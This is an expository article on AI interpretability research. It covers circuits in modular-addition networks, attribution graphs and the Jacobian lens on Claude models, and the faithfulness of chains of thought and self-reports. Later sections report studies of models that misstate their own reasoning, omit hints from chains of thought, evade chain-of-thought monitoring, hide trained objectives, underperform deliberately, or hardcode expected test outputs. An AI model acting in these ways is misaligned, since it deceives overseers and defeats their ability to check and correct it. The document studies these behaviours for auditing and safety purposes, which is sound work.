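In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out almost the entire computation of a small network that adds numbers modulo 113. Adding modulo 113 is like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which is past 112, so the answer is 150 − 113 = 37.

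Nanda and colleagues used a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with a single layer and 512 neurons. It received two numbers and scored each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent, so by then it had learned more than a list of answers.

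The first clue to the network's method was that its activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. Nanda and colleagues used Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies. They found that the network relied on only five of the 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

Each frequency arranges the numbers around a circle. At frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at an angle of *a* × *k* × 360/113 degrees. At frequency 14, after dropping complete turns, 100 sits at 140.2 degrees and 50 sits at 70.1 degrees. Adding these angles gives 210.3 degrees, which is where 37 sits. The network needs no separate step to subtract 113, because moving 113 places is always a whole number of turns.

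The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine. If *w* stands for 2π*k*/113, which is one step around the circle in radians, the first stage of the network turns *a* and *b* into the cosines and sines of *wa* and *wb*. The middle of the network combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

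The last stage compares the resulting angle with the angle of every possible answer *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

A cosine reaches its highest value, 1, when the angle is a whole number of turns. For *c* = 37, *a* + *b* − *c* is 113, which gives a whole number of turns at every frequency, so all five cosines equal 1. No other answer makes all five equal 1. The table shows the five cosines for 37 and three wrong answers.

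| Frequency | 37 | 38 | 45 | 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

One frequency would not be enough to distinguish the right answer, 37, from every wrong one. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, almost the same as 37. But the other frequencies give 45 lower scores, and when the network adds all five, the highest-scoring wrong answers (21 and 53) get only about half the score of the right answer. The trained network weights the five frequencies somewhat unequally, so its actual scores differ from these, but sums of this form account for 95 percent of the variation in them.

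This account could still have been wrong, so Nanda and colleagues altered the network to see whether it behaved as the account predicted. They measured how the changes affected its loss, the error score that training reduces.

- They replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values calculated from simple formulas in sines and cosines. The loss rose by 3 percent and the accuracy didn't change.
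- They removed single frequencies from the network's scores. Removing any of the five made the loss much worse, and removing any other did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 percent.
- On their account, the last stage reads only ten patterns of neuron activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only these ten halved the loss. Removing them raised it from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers an equal chance (4.73).

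The improvements are the most convincing evidence because they mean that the activity left out of the explanation was, on balance, hurting the network's performance. The other 79 neurons don't fit a single frequency as closely, so the explanation is incomplete, but the network evidently depends on little that the explanation omits.

Looking inside also showed that the rotation method took shape between about the 1,400th and 9,400th pass through the data, while the network was still failing on new pairs. Anyone who tested only its answers during that time would have concluded that it had merely memorised its examples.

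The computation looks alien, and few people would design an adding machine this way, but the mathematics that explains it is centuries old. The network was a favourable case for analysis because the researchers knew exactly what task it performed and a single circuit carried out the whole task. The analysis still took a lot of manual effort.

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention, the component that moves information between words in a transformer, can learn a different algorithm for modular addition that doesn't use the trigonometric identities. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found waves and the same identities in a very different type of network that generates images. All of these networks can give the right answers,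 so nobody could tell from a network's answers on ordinary sums which algorithm it uses.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, according to Ameisen and colleagues, some of its features track the approximate size of the answer, while others work like a lookup table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Addition was easy to study because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature was active. When they had only examples of ordinary text, they mislabelled some of these features.

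### From Dallas to Austin

Ameisen and colleagues developed *attribution graphs* to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. An attribution graph maps the features that led to a particular output and how strongly each contributed to the next. The researchers start with a prompt and the word the model produced, and proceed as follows.

1. They train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder copies its own input. The transcoder instead receives what goes into the model's neurons and tries to reproduce what comes out, so its features can stand in for the neurons. Its loss also consists of a copying error and a penalty for using too many features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a time.
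2. They run the prompt and record where the features fail to reproduce the neurons' output. An *error node* in the graph makes up each difference. They also hold the model's attention fixed, as it was in the original run.
3. With these parts fixed, each feature's effect on a later feature is simply its activation multiplied by a weight. A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input.
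4. They delete the parts of the graph that matter least, label the remaining features, and group those with similar meanings.
5. They go back to the original model and suppress or activate some of the features, to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in its training data.

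The graph contained both kinds of path. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that prompt the model to name a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features then both activated features that make the model say "Austin". A shortcut also led to "Austin" without passing through the Texas features.

After settling on their labels, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it answered with something other than a capital. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they replaced the Texas features in the original run with these, the model answered "Sacramento".

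That last test is strong evidence that the model uses an internal representation of the state. If it had only memorised the ending of the sentence, replacing Texas with California should not have produced the capital of California. The evidence for the shortcut from Dallas to Austin is weaker, because the transcoder may have introduced some of it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows in a toy model that this kind of transcoder can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of single steps.

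Anthropic chose its published examples because they worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even in these cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. This estimate is a rough judgement by the people who built the method, but if every prompt they tried has an explanation that people can understand, the detection probability is only about 0.25. An uninformative graph is therefore very weak evidence that no such explanation exists.

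The failures often have known causes. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options, and it correctly chose (B), 1945. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on text following "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. That step evidently happened in the attention, which the method holds fixed and doesn't explain. In another test, they asked for malware in garbled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly everything in the graph for the garbled words was an error node, so they could not trace the refusal to its source.

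A null result can also leave open what the model did. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for the rhyme word, such as "rabbit", are often active before it starts the second line. They found such features in only about half the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word, or that the model may not always plan.

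### Words the model has not said

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which reads newer models with a different method, the *Jacobian lens*. The lens translates the activations at one layer into a ranked list of words that they would, on average, make the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

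Let *h* be the list of activations at some layer. A table of numbers called a Jacobian records how much a small change in *h* changes the activations at the final layer. The researchers averaged this table over a thousand prompts to get *J*, so that it captures a general tendency to output a word rather than effects specific to one sentence. The model has a fixed table *U* that turns its final activations into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The lens calculates *U* × norm(*J* × *h*), where "norm" rescales the numbers, and sorts the words by score.

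One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers "8". Neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider", but the lens detects it in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the spider pattern for the ant pattern, the answer changed to "6". They repeated this with 50 prompts that need an unspoken step, each time swapping the hidden concept for another of the same kind. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fits the new concept in 54 percent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each did so in 70 percent.

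The exchange may have worked only because the spider pattern already contained a trace of the answer "8", which was replaced with a "6". To test this, the researchers also exchanged the answers directly and compared the layers at which the two changes took effect. Exchanging the animals worked at earlier layers, by a median of about 17 percent of the network's depth, as we would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then determines how many legs it has. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of the list in that order in successive layers of Opus 4.5.

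The lens also detected the planned rhyme in a couplet. After a first line ending in "night", the model was going to end the second with "coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. Two different tools have therefore detected this kind of planning in models from different generations. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, by an outside author, reproduces a small example of the lens on an openly available model.

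The researchers also tried the lens on two models trained to misbehave. They found "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. These words are clues for an investigator to follow up, but they don't explain any particular output.

Seeing a word in the lens doesn't mean the model is using it for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and found the word "Spanish" in the lens whatever task they set. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model, it named French as the language of the passage, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It evidently tracks the language somewhere else for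 that task.

The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When the model continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks each line at about the right place, so it must keep some count of the characters. Yet the lens shows no numbers while the model is writing. When the researchers ask the model how long the lines are, numbers appear in the lens, and swapping them changes the answer. An analyst who used only the lens, and only while the model was writing, might have concluded that the model kept no count.

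### How much remains unread

Error nodes are the most direct measure of what attribution graphs leave out. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised error of 21.7 percent for the largest transcoder they trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, meaning that its features failed to reproduce roughly that share of the variation in the neurons' output. The figure was about 11.5 percent on a much smaller language model.

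Someone still has to interpret the other 78 percent by finding out what the features mean and how they work together, and labels are often too coarse. Errors also build up as a computation passes through the layers. When the researchers replaced all of the small model's neurons with the transcoder's features, the result predicted the same next word as the original only half the time, on prompts chosen to leave out the easiest words. In one example graph, features accounted for 80 percent of the direct inputs to the parts that mattered most, but the researchers could trace only 61 percent of the influence on the output all the way back to the words of the prompt. The error figure also leaves out attention.

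The Jacobian lens reads a much smaller part of the activations. Gurnee and colleagues found that the patterns it can translate never made up more than 10 percent of the variation in a layer. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists of words it produces are mostly noise. The lens also only works for concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, although the researchers describe ways to extend it to phrases.

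However, a small part of the model's internal activity can strongly affect its answers. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's pattern for a concept into the part the lens can read, which made up 6 or 7 percent of the variation, and the rest. They then asked the model to think of something and name it. Swapping only the readable part for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped only the rest. The readable part seems to matter most for reasoning in several steps and for reporting what the model is thinking about. Anthropic writes in a summary of the work that most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts and using correct grammar, doesn't involve this part.

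Whether the remainder is shrinking depends on the comparison, but for a given model it has shrunk as the tools improved. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders with more features made smaller errors and gave more complete graphs, though each increase in size helped less than the last. Improving the transcoder's design helped more. On the example prompt above, the new type traced 61 percent of the influence back to the prompt, compared with 37 percent for an earlier type with the same number of features. If the new type sometimes merges several steps into one, as the 2026 paper suggests, part of that gain may not be real.

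The comparison across models is less encouraging. The error for Claude 3.5 Haiku was almost twice that for the small model, even though its transcoder had three times as many features. The 2026 results can't show whether the unread part of the newest models is larger or smaller than it was in 2025, because a 21.7 percent error in copying one model's neurons and a 10 percent readable share in another model's layers measure different things. The lens is a different kind of progress. It reveals hidden steps in newer and more capable models, and interventions confirm many of them.

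An error node marks activity that a particular transcoder failed to capture. Some of that activity becomes readable when researchers train a larger transcoder, so error nodes are not evidence that it is beyond human understanding. But past progress does not guarantee that the rest will become readable, and researchers disagree about whether trying to read it is the best use of their time. Anthropic's researchers could not say why the model refused the garbled request for malware, even though they had all the weights and activations and the best tools they had built. They name possible remedies that nobody had yet tried on this refusal, such as better transcoders and a way to trace attention.

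## What an AI's own account of its reasoning can show

Language models write fluently about their own reasoning, so someone who can't read a model's activations might read what it writes instead. This text comes in three kinds that are easy to confuse. A *chain of thought* is the text a model writes as intermediate reasoning before its answer. An *after-the-fact explanation* is its reply when asked how it reached an earlier answer. A *report on an internal state* describes something inside the model, such as a concept that is active while it writes.

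A chain of thought can help produce the answer, because the model processes its own earlier words as it writes later ones. If it works out 17 × 4 + 5 by first writing "17 × 4 = 68", the 68 is an input to the next step. An explanation written after the answer can't have affected it. A report on an internal state is informative only if that state influences the report.

### Carrying the one

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the answer and separately looking up its last digit. In Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph, the estimate is near 92, and the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 gives a last digit of 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

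The researchers then asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph shows a different one. To check that the model hadn't switched methods for this conversation, the researchers traced how it got 95 there too and found the same features as before.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. Nothing in training forced its explanation of addition to match how it adds. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, and it learned to add as training adjusted its weights until the sums came out right.

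The researchers recovered the mechanism even though the model's account of it was false. They also found it where nobody would have thought to ask about addition. For example, the feature for 6 plus 9 is active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998.

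If the model had replied that the answer just came to it, that reply would have been less misleading than its explanation about carrying the one. But the researchers could not have learned from it whether they could find the mechanism.

### What a chain of thought leaves out

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares some chains of thought with the computation behind them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, features for the square root of 64 were active, as its written steps suggested. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, its written steps reported a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. Finding no trace is weak evidence on its own, because the method often misses things. The evidence is better in a third case, where the researchers gave the model a hint about the answer and saw it work backwards from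 the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer.

Researchers can test chains of thought on a larger scale by planting the influence themselves. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Chen and colleagues inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions for two *reasoning models*, models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint influenced the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

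These experiments are positive controls for reading a model's chain of thought, and the acknowledgment rate is the probability that such a reading detects this kind of influence. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a hint did or didn't decide an answer, and then finds no mention of the hint. If models acknowledge 25 percent of such influences and never mention a hint that had no effect, the probability that the hint decided the answer falls only from 50 to 43 percent. At an acknowledgment rate of 90 percent, it would fall to 9 percent.

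Young ran a similar test on 12 openly available reasoning models with 498 questions. He counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. The models acknowledged the hint in 70 percent of these cases, with rates ranging from 40 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

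The rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. For his main figures, Young used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the chain of thought presented the answer as depending on the hint. His second method counted any chain of thought with telltale words, such as "the professor said", as an acknowledgment and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

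| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% | 69% |
| An expert believes this answer | 54% | 97% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79% | 88% |

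The gap is probably so large for the expert's opinion because a model can mention the professor and then claim to have reached the same answer for other reasons. The criterion may also help explain why Young found 75 percent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure. Other possible reasons are that he used more explicit hints and that the model may have changed in the meantime.

The answers that users see reveal less than the chains of thought behind them. In a rough keyword count, about 87 percent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 29 percent of the final answers. Young thinks the models systematically suppress the acknowledgment, but some of the gap may arise because final answers are short and stick to the question. Reasoning models still mention such cues significantly more often than non-reasoning models, according to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning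 Models More Faithful?* (2025).

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what had influenced the answer even when the chain of thought left it out, because they had planted the hint and could compare the model's answers with and without it.

### Asking a model about its own activations

Researchers can also plant an internal state and see whether the model reports it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which Lindsey implanted concepts in several Claude models. To find the pattern for "dust", for example, he recorded a model's activations when he asked it to talk about dust, and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials, he added the pattern to the model's activations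 as it answered.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing something and then named the right concept. The report had to come first because the model could otherwise have inferred the concept from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best injection layer and strength. None of the publicly released models claimed to detect an injected thought in 100 trials where nothing was injected.

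To test whether the implanted patterns just made the models more likely to say yes, Lindsey used the same patterns with unrelated questions that Opus 4.1 normally answers with no. The model didn't say yes more often.

In another experiment, which relied less on asking about injected thoughts, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident, but it often accepted the word as intended if he had also implanted the pattern for "bread" in its earlier activations. Its answer therefore depended on those activations as well as on the text.

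In one failed trial, with "ocean" implanted, the model replied that it detected no injected thought but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When it did name the right concept, it often also described how the thought felt, and the experiment can't show whether those descriptions were true.

Later work suggests that models notice a disturbance much more reliably than they identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models. The models could tell that something was unusual but not what it was, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections but asks whether they represent their own states at all, since they might only react to an irregularity and then report it.

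*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how the open model Gemma3-27B detects the disturbance. Some features respond to it and suppress others that would make the model answer no. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. The model's tendency to answer no hides much of its ability to detect the disturbance. When the researchers removed the activation pattern linked to refusing requests, the detection rate at one setting rose from 11 to 64 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7 percent.

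In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected concepts into a version of Qwen with 32 billion weights. The model normally denied that anything had been injected, but its activations contained clear signs that it had detected the concepts. These signs faded in the last layers. When the researchers first gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, with hardly any more false alarms. A model's account of its inner workings therefore depends partly on its training and on what it has just read.

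### Reasoning in odd words or in none

A chain of thought may also be hard to read. Training that rewards only right answers does nothing to keep the text in ordinary language. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero, an early reasoning model trained in roughly this way, produced chains of thought that mixed languages and were often hard to follow.

Suppose the bank replaces its network with a language model. For a refused applicant, the model's chain of thought reads "inc ok, dbt ok, lk hi, no". The analyst can guess that "inc" is income and "dbt" is debts, but she doesn't know what "lk" means. She can look for other applications that produce it. If she suspects it stands for late payments, she can remove those from the application and see whether "lk" disappears. She can also replace "lk" with "late payments", let the model continue, and see whether it reaches the same decision.

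Young describes earlier work on Claude models in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased them. The effect on the final answer varied a good deal between tasks. If deleting an odd word doesn't change the answer, the word may have had no role in the decision and may have no hidden meaning to understand.

Some reasoning produces no text. To name Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first identified the state as Texas without writing that down, and every language model does some computation like this before each word. The number of layers normally limits how much it can do, so a longer computation has to use written words for its intermediate steps. A *looped transformer* relaxes this limit by sending its activations through the same layers several times before writing the next word.

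OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses this design. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until humans could not follow a model's reasoning steps at all. That is a serious worry for anyone who relies on reading the text, but a looped model still has activations, which its developer can record after each pass.

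### Translating activations into sentences

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. Each oracle is a further-trained copy of the model under study that receives activations in places where it would normally receive words. The oracles matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on tests that resemble a safety audit, but they can have blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the oracle can put it into words.

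To train an oracle, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by training a pair of models. One turns a list of activations into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the list from the text alone. Training reduces the difference between the original list and the rebuilt one. A sparse autoencoder is trained the same way, but it uses a list of features instead of a text. The trained pairs recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

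The decoded texts have led to at least one good explanation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The texts suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples where someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

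The researchers also tested whether the texts describe something the model uses. After the first line of the rhyme about the carrot and the rabbit, the decoded text mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, edited related words to match, and converted both versions back into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the model's activations, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked about half the time.

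However, training rewards a text for being useful to the second model, and a false text can be useful. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a pair of models that started from descriptions Claude had deliberately made false. After training, the pair recovered 68 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 70 percent for a normal pair, although more than 99 percent of its claims were still wrong. This may be partly because the texts usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which helps a great deal in rebuilding the activations. The experiment used a small, older model, and even the normal pair was right only 8 percent of the time. The decoder for Opus 4.6 did better, getting about 64 percent of its claims about a passage's theme right, but only 24 percent of its claims about details.

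*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar pattern. The true account of an activation beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat fluent accounts with one to four falsified claims only 56 to 64 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. A decoded text can therefore be a good guide to the general subject but a poor guide to the details.

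Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by briefly rewarding accurate ones at the end of training. They also had the model Qwen3-8B answer mathematics problems without a chain of thought, and decoded its activations from just before the answer into text. Some of the texts named a suitable technique, such as a formula relating the roots of an equation to its coefficients. They checked only that the technique was plausible for the problem, so the model may have used another one. With longer training, the activations could be rebuilt more accurately from the texts, but the texts named suitable techniques less often.

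Their improvements didn't help with determining whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which is what the hint experiments test. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a model's activations may hold little information about what it would have done otherwise. Someone who can remove the hint and ask the model again can find out without that information.

### How readable the newest models are

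OpenAI's *Safety overview* of 3 September 2026 acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra is less *monitorable* than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone who reads its chain of thought is less able to detect misbehaviour. Astra's model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

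The company also reports that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, and that it has seen no sign of hidden messages in the chain of thought. These are the developer's measurements of its own product, but a company has little to gain from exaggerating a problem like this decline, so the decline is probably real. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. OpenAI can still access Astra's activations, no matter how little the text reveals.

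### When a model says its reasons can't be put into words

Suppose a model answers a difficult question and adds that its reasons cannot be put into human language. Models learn from text in which people say this about hunches, art and God, so the model could produce the claim without having examined its own reasoning. The claim therefore needs independent support. An investigator could look for that support by asking the model about computations she already understands, such as how it adds two-digit numbers. If the model describes those as inexpressible too, she can disregard the claim.

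Even if the statement accurately described what the model can report about itself, someone else might still be able to put its reasons into words. Bazzani and Mossing found something close to this in Qwen3-8B. They asked it when a passage from an old book was written, what an essay writer's native language was, and how old a blogger was, phrasing each question in 32 ways. For almost every phrasing, the model did better when it read decoded descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. The decoder, which is also a language model, may have drawn some of the inferences itself. But the activations evidently held information that Qwen could not report when asked directly, and the decoder expressed it in ordinary English.

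## How interpretability methods miss explanations that exist and find ones that do not

To learn how often a method misses explanations, researchers have to try it on a system that somebody already understands. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles. It has 3,510 transistors, and engineers understand it at every level, from single switches to the instructions it carries out. A simulation gave Jonas and Kording every connection and the state of every transistor while the chip started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

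They first disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, but these transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add binary digits, and none is specialised for a game. A careless analyst might have concluded that one of them was specific to Donkey Kong.

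Other methods also gave mixed results. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions of the chip found some real connections and missed others. Another method picked out the chip's clock signal, which is real but explains little about how the chip processes information.

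None of this came close to what engineering students learn, which is that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. The methods missed an explanation that certainly existed, even with complete data. Jonas and Kording used fairly basic methods and only watched the games start. They think the disabling experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Nanda and colleagues' success with a network that only added modulo 113 supports this.

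### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can build a positive control for neural networks by writing a short program and translating it directly into a transformer's weights, so that the program is the correct explanation. However, these weights look unlike those that training produces, and a method might succeed or fail for that reason alone. Semi-synthetic benchmarks reduce this problem because their designers train a network so that particular parts of it carry out a chosen circuit. Researchers can also plant a hidden objective or habit in an ordinary language model and ask investigators to find it, much as astronomers plant artificial signals in their data.

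Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a simpler control with no network. They made up lists of 100 numbers to stand in for activations, each the sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200. Some features occurred far more often than others, as in real models. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder on the lists. All four reproduced about 71 percent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent.

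An autoencoder can therefore copy activations fairly well using the wrong features. The correct features it did recover were nearly all among the most common. This matters for the loan network because a puzzling refusal may well depend on a rare feature.

The result depends on the set-up. When all 3,200 features were equally common, the best autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of them and another recovered 3. The features also pointed in random directions, but those of a real network are probably more orderly.

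### Hunting for planted behaviour

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a game by Taylor and colleagues, in which access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

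Three of the four teams succeeded, for an estimated detection rate of 75 percent. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent, and all four teams studied the same model.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which made larger tests possible. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an openly available model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and usually had one additional tool. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

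The table shows how much a null result at each of these success rates should raise the confidence of someone who starts out 10 percent confident that there is nothing to find.

| Search | Success rate | Probability of nothing to find, after a null result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four human teams, one model | 75% | 31% |
| AI investigator with its best tool | 58.0% | 21% |
| AI investigator, chat only | 35.5% | 15% |
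| AI investigator, easiest type of model, average over tools | 51.3% | 19% |
| AI investigator, hardest type of model, average over tools | 22.2% | 12% |

The easiest and hardest models had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in training. The easiest learned their behaviour from documents describing it, while the hardest learned theirs from example conversations and were then trained more strongly against confessing.

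The best tool used a second model to write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue, without examining the target's internals. Tools that read or altered activations helped somewhat with the easiest models and slightly lowered the success rate on those with the stronger training against confessing. They could still help a lot in particular cases. The investigator discovered one model's scepticism of laws regulating AI in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder.

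Sometimes a tool revealed the evidence but the investigator failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features for the format of programming competitions, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A detection probability therefore describes the whole search, including the person or program that interprets the results. The bank's analyst may have had the explanation for the refusal on her screen without recognising it.

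These tests measure whether an investigator can find out what a model tends to do. They don't measure whether the investigator can explain how the model does it, which is probably harder. The scoring also ignores wrong guesses, so an investigator who makes nine wrong guesses and one correct one gets full marks.

### Features in a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested so many spots that some matched by chance, and they had deliberately left out the usual correction for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. It compares the salmon to a network with random weights, which has learned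 nothing.

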